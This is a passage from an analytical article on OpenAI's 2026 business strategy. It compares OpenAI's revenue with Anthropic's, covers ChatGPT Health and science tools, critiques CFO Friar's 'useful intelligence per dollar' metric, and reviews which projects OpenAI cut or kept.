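| First | $5.7 billion | $4.7 billion |
| Second | $6.7 billion | $11.6 billion |
| Third | $10 billion | $17.0 billion |

Anthropic's third-quarter figure comes from its prospectus, which 孙 (2026) cites in *曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿*. The two earlier figures follow from its half-year revenue of $16.3 billion and its 47% growth in the third quarter. The two companies count sales through partners differently, so the table overstates Anthropic's lead by an unknown amount.

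OpenAI's revenue grew nearly 50% in the third quarter, slightly faster than Anthropic's. Anthropic's growth had slowed from more than 140% in the previous quarter, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). But Anthropic started from a larger base, so its revenue lead widened from $4.9 billion to $7 billion.

Anthropic's prospectus also helps explain why both companies want coding customers. Business users of Claude who don't use Claude Code spend less than $75 a month on average. The top 5% of those who do use it spend about 20 times as much, 虎嗅网 reports. That is up to $1,500 a month, which is what 75 ChatGPT Plus subscribers pay in total.

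OpenAI has tried to win these customers on price. OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, admitted at a July staff meeting that the company had been catching up in coding, Quartz (2026) reports. He said people who "went deep on Claude Code" had ended up with very high bills and were looking for an alternative.

### Health and science

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in early January, before Friar published her essay. Users can connect medical records and apps such as Apple Health so that ChatGPT can take them into account, and OpenAI promised not to train its models on personal medical data, according to Estrada. The day after the launch, OpenAI announced a version of ChatGPT for hospitals and named several large American hospital groups as early customers. Neither announcement contained evidence that anyone's health had improved.

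Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai soon tested ChatGPT Health with written cases, and *Nature Medicine* published their results in February. In 52% of the cases that doctors considered emergencies, ChatGPT Health recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. OpenAI has released several new models since then, so the current version may do better. In a more encouraging study from 2025, before the plan, OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, found that clinicians with an AI assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than colleagues without it.

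In late January, OpenAI launched Prism, a free workspace where scientists can write papers with a model's help. In February, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that experiments designed by GPT-5 and run by an automated laboratory had lowered the cost of making a protein without living cells by 40%. This is a measured gain, but it covers a single process and comes from the companies' own report.

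Neither health nor science seems to have become a large source of revenue. In 杨's account, Friar did not name either among the causes of the third quarter's growth. Health care ranked sixth or seventh of eight industries on each of the four measures of business use that OpenAI published over the summer. "Professional, Scientific, and Technical Services" ranked first on two of them, but that category includes law firms and consultancies, so it is a poor measure of how much scientists use OpenAI's products.

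Friar expects science to bring in revenue partly through licences and prices that depend on results. Constellation Research doubts that customers like such pricing as much as sellers do. A drug company might reasonably prefer to pay for tokens and keep all the proceeds from its drugs.

### The "mismatch" and useful intelligence per dollar

After Davos, Friar said that most companies make only shallow use of what AI can do. A company might pay for a model that can reconcile its accounts but use it only to polish emails. Estrada reports that the finance chiefs Friar met at Davos accepted that AI was coming but wanted clean data, simpler systems and evidence of a return.

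By summer many companies had the opposite worry, that they were using AI heavily and getting too little for it. Axios' *OpenAI's CFO pitches a new way to measure AI's value* reports that one executive oversaw an accidental Claude bill of half a billion dollars in a month. Friar responded on 17 July with OpenAI's *A scorecard for the AI age* (2026). She proposes that companies measure "useful intelligence per dollar", and asks whether AI completes work that matters, what each successful task costs, how dependable the results are, and whether each dollar buys more work as use grows.

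She gives no formula for the overall measure, but she does explain how to calculate the cost of a successful task. A company adds up everything it spent on the work, including employees' time, checking and repeated attempts, and divides the total by the number of tasks that met its standard. With invented numbers, suppose a company has two models review 100 contracts each, and its staff spend $15 worth of time checking each review:

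| | Cheaper model | More expensive model |
|---|---|---|
| Charge for the model | $100 | $500 |
| Staff time | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| Reviews that met the standard | 60 | 90 |
| Cost per successful review | $26.67 | $22.22 |

The more expensive model costs less per success because staff time makes up most of the total. If nobody had to check the work, the cheaper model would cost $1.67 per success, against $5.56 for the more expensive one. Many companies seem to have noticed this. Executives told Axios that they increasingly send everyday tasks to the cheapest model that can do them and save the most capable models for the hardest work. Axios also notes that OpenAI has an incentive to promote a measure that can make expensive models look cheap.

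Friar's first question is about work that matters, but her calculation includes no way to put a dollar value on that work, so a well-written report that nobody reads would count as a success. The company also sets its own standard for success and can improve its score by lowering that standard. Tasks with mistakes that the staff miss count as successes too. The costs she lists do not explicitly include cleaning up data and reorganizing work, which the finance chiefs in Davos considered a large part of the problem.

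OpenAI has not applied useful intelligence per dollar to its customers as a group. In August, less than a month after Friar told companies to look beyond adoption, it published two studies that mainly count adoption, messages and tokens. *Enterprise signals* acknowledges that tokens are an imperfect measure of business value, and Chatterji and colleagues say they did not measure effects on productivity. OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026), which introduces both studies, gives the example of Virgin Atlantic, whose engineers use Codex to rework old code in 30 minutes instead of two weeks. To calculate useful intelligence per dollar, the airline would also need to know how often Codex failed, what the checking cost and what the new code was worth.

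Forlini highlights a finding by Chatterji and colleagues that companies' revenue per employee had no statistically significant relationship with how heavily they used ChatGPT. The revenue figures date from before the companies adopted ChatGPT, so the finding shows only that companies that already earned more per employee did not go on to use it more heavily, not that ChatGPT failed to raise revenue.

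### What OpenAI dropped

OpenAI's stated priorities changed twice in the months around Friar's essay. In early December 2025, Altman declared a "code red" over the quality of ChatGPT and told staff that other work, including advertising, would have to wait, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI announced the ads about six weeks later. In March 2026, Simo told staff that OpenAI had to avoid being "distracted by side quests" and had to "nail productivity", especially for business customers. She called Anthropic's gains a "wake-up call".

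There is good evidence that Simo made these remarks. Quartz's *OpenAI's top executives are shifting focus toward coding and enterprise* cites The Wall Street Journal for them, and Peers writes in *OpenAI, Musk and Focus* that The Information also reported them. OpenAI declined to comment. According to all of these reports, Altman and the research chief, Mark Chen, were still deciding what to cut.

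TBPN Digest went further, reporting that OpenAI was closing the Sora video app, its Atlas web browser and its hardware work. OpenAI did announce on 24 March that it would shut down Sora. The closure also ended a deal under which Disney was to invest $1 billion in OpenAI and license its characters for the app. The Decoder (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to merge Atlas with ChatGPT and Codex in a single desktop program. The hardware report was wrong, or soon out of date, since Friar still listed devices among OpenAI's products in August.

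OpenAI put more into business sales. It planned a joint venture with TPG, Bain Capital and other private-equity firms to bring its technology into the companies they own. 孙, citing The Information, reports that OpenAI also moved resources to Codex. But it kept taking on unrelated projects. On 2 April, about three weeks after the "side quests" speech, Simo announced that OpenAI was buying the technology talk show TBPN, as Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026) notes.

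Ads and hardware would both have failed Simo's test of business productivity. Ads probably survived because they earn money from answers that OpenAI already has to pay for. Sora's video generation, by contrast, takes a lot of computing capacity that Codex could use. The case for keeping the hardware is less obvious, because it will use cash for at least another year before it earns anything. But OpenAI had already paid for io, and io's team of former Apple product designers could not easily have switched to developing coding models.

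### One system or too many projects

Friar defends the breadth of OpenAI's work in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (2026). She describes "one integrated system" that runs from data centers and chips through the models to consumer and business products and "AI-native devices". She argues that chips OpenAI designs for its own models make answers cheaper to produce, so customers can use AI for work that was previously too expensive. In her account, OpenAI learns from that use how to improve the models, which serve every product. In OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), she adds that wider adoption gives the company a better view of future demand.

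She doesn't mention ads in this list, but they fit the argument if people who use ChatGPT free at home later bring it to work, as Friar's January essay described. How much this helps OpenAI sell to their employers is uncertain. Anthropic had only about 40 million customers when it went public, compared with ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, and still earned more, so a huge consumer audience may help with business sales but isn't necessary.

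The opposing view is that OpenAI tried to do too much. Landymore contrasts its "scattershot approach" with Anthropic's "leaner operation", and notes that OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter alone exceeded Anthropic's total operating losses to date. Futurism's *Code Crimson* had already suggested in March that OpenAI had spread itself too thin. Some of OpenAI's leaders seem to have agreed. CTech's *“Code red”: OpenAI rethinks its all-things-AI strategy* quotes senior officials as saying that "doing everything all at once" had put the company on the defensive. These officials' statements carry more weight than the commentary, much of which relies on the same Wall Street Journal report.

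The third-quarter results fit both views. Business revenue doubled after OpenAI closed Sora and moved resources to Codex, as the critics would expect. But consumer revenue also grew, while OpenAI was expanding ads and developing hardware. OpenAI had also released better models and cut prices, which could explain the growth without any change of focus.

OpenAI could find better evidence in its own records. Friar's argument would be stronger if companies whose employees already used ChatGPT privately bought more from OpenAI than similar companies whose employees didn't. The critics' case would be stronger if Codex releases had slipped because other projects were using engineers or computing capacity that Codex needed.

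The stall in revenue since September is weaker evidence for the critics than it looks, because the poor reception of GPT-6.2 may partly explain it. Even a company with a single product can release a disappointing model. 虎嗅网 reports that in the week to 3 December, GPT-6.2 Astra took 5.9% of estimated spending on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers switch easily between companies' models, compared with 23.9% for GPT-6 Astra at the same point after its release. But revenue was already flat before GPT-6.2 came out, so the model explains only part of the stall. OpenAI has also said that pausing the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety hurt its competitive position.

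Friar attributes Anthropic's lead to distribution. She said in November that Anthropic had shown her the value of selling through several cloud companies, while OpenAI's contract with Microsoft had held it back. OpenAI began selling ChatGPT Enterprise through Amazon's cloud marketplace on 9 November, and in early December the two companies agreed to send engineers to customers together. Friar expects such deals to help a great deal in 2027. If business sales pick up then while OpenAI keeps its ads and hardware, that would suggest the Microsoft contract held the company back more than the number of projects did.
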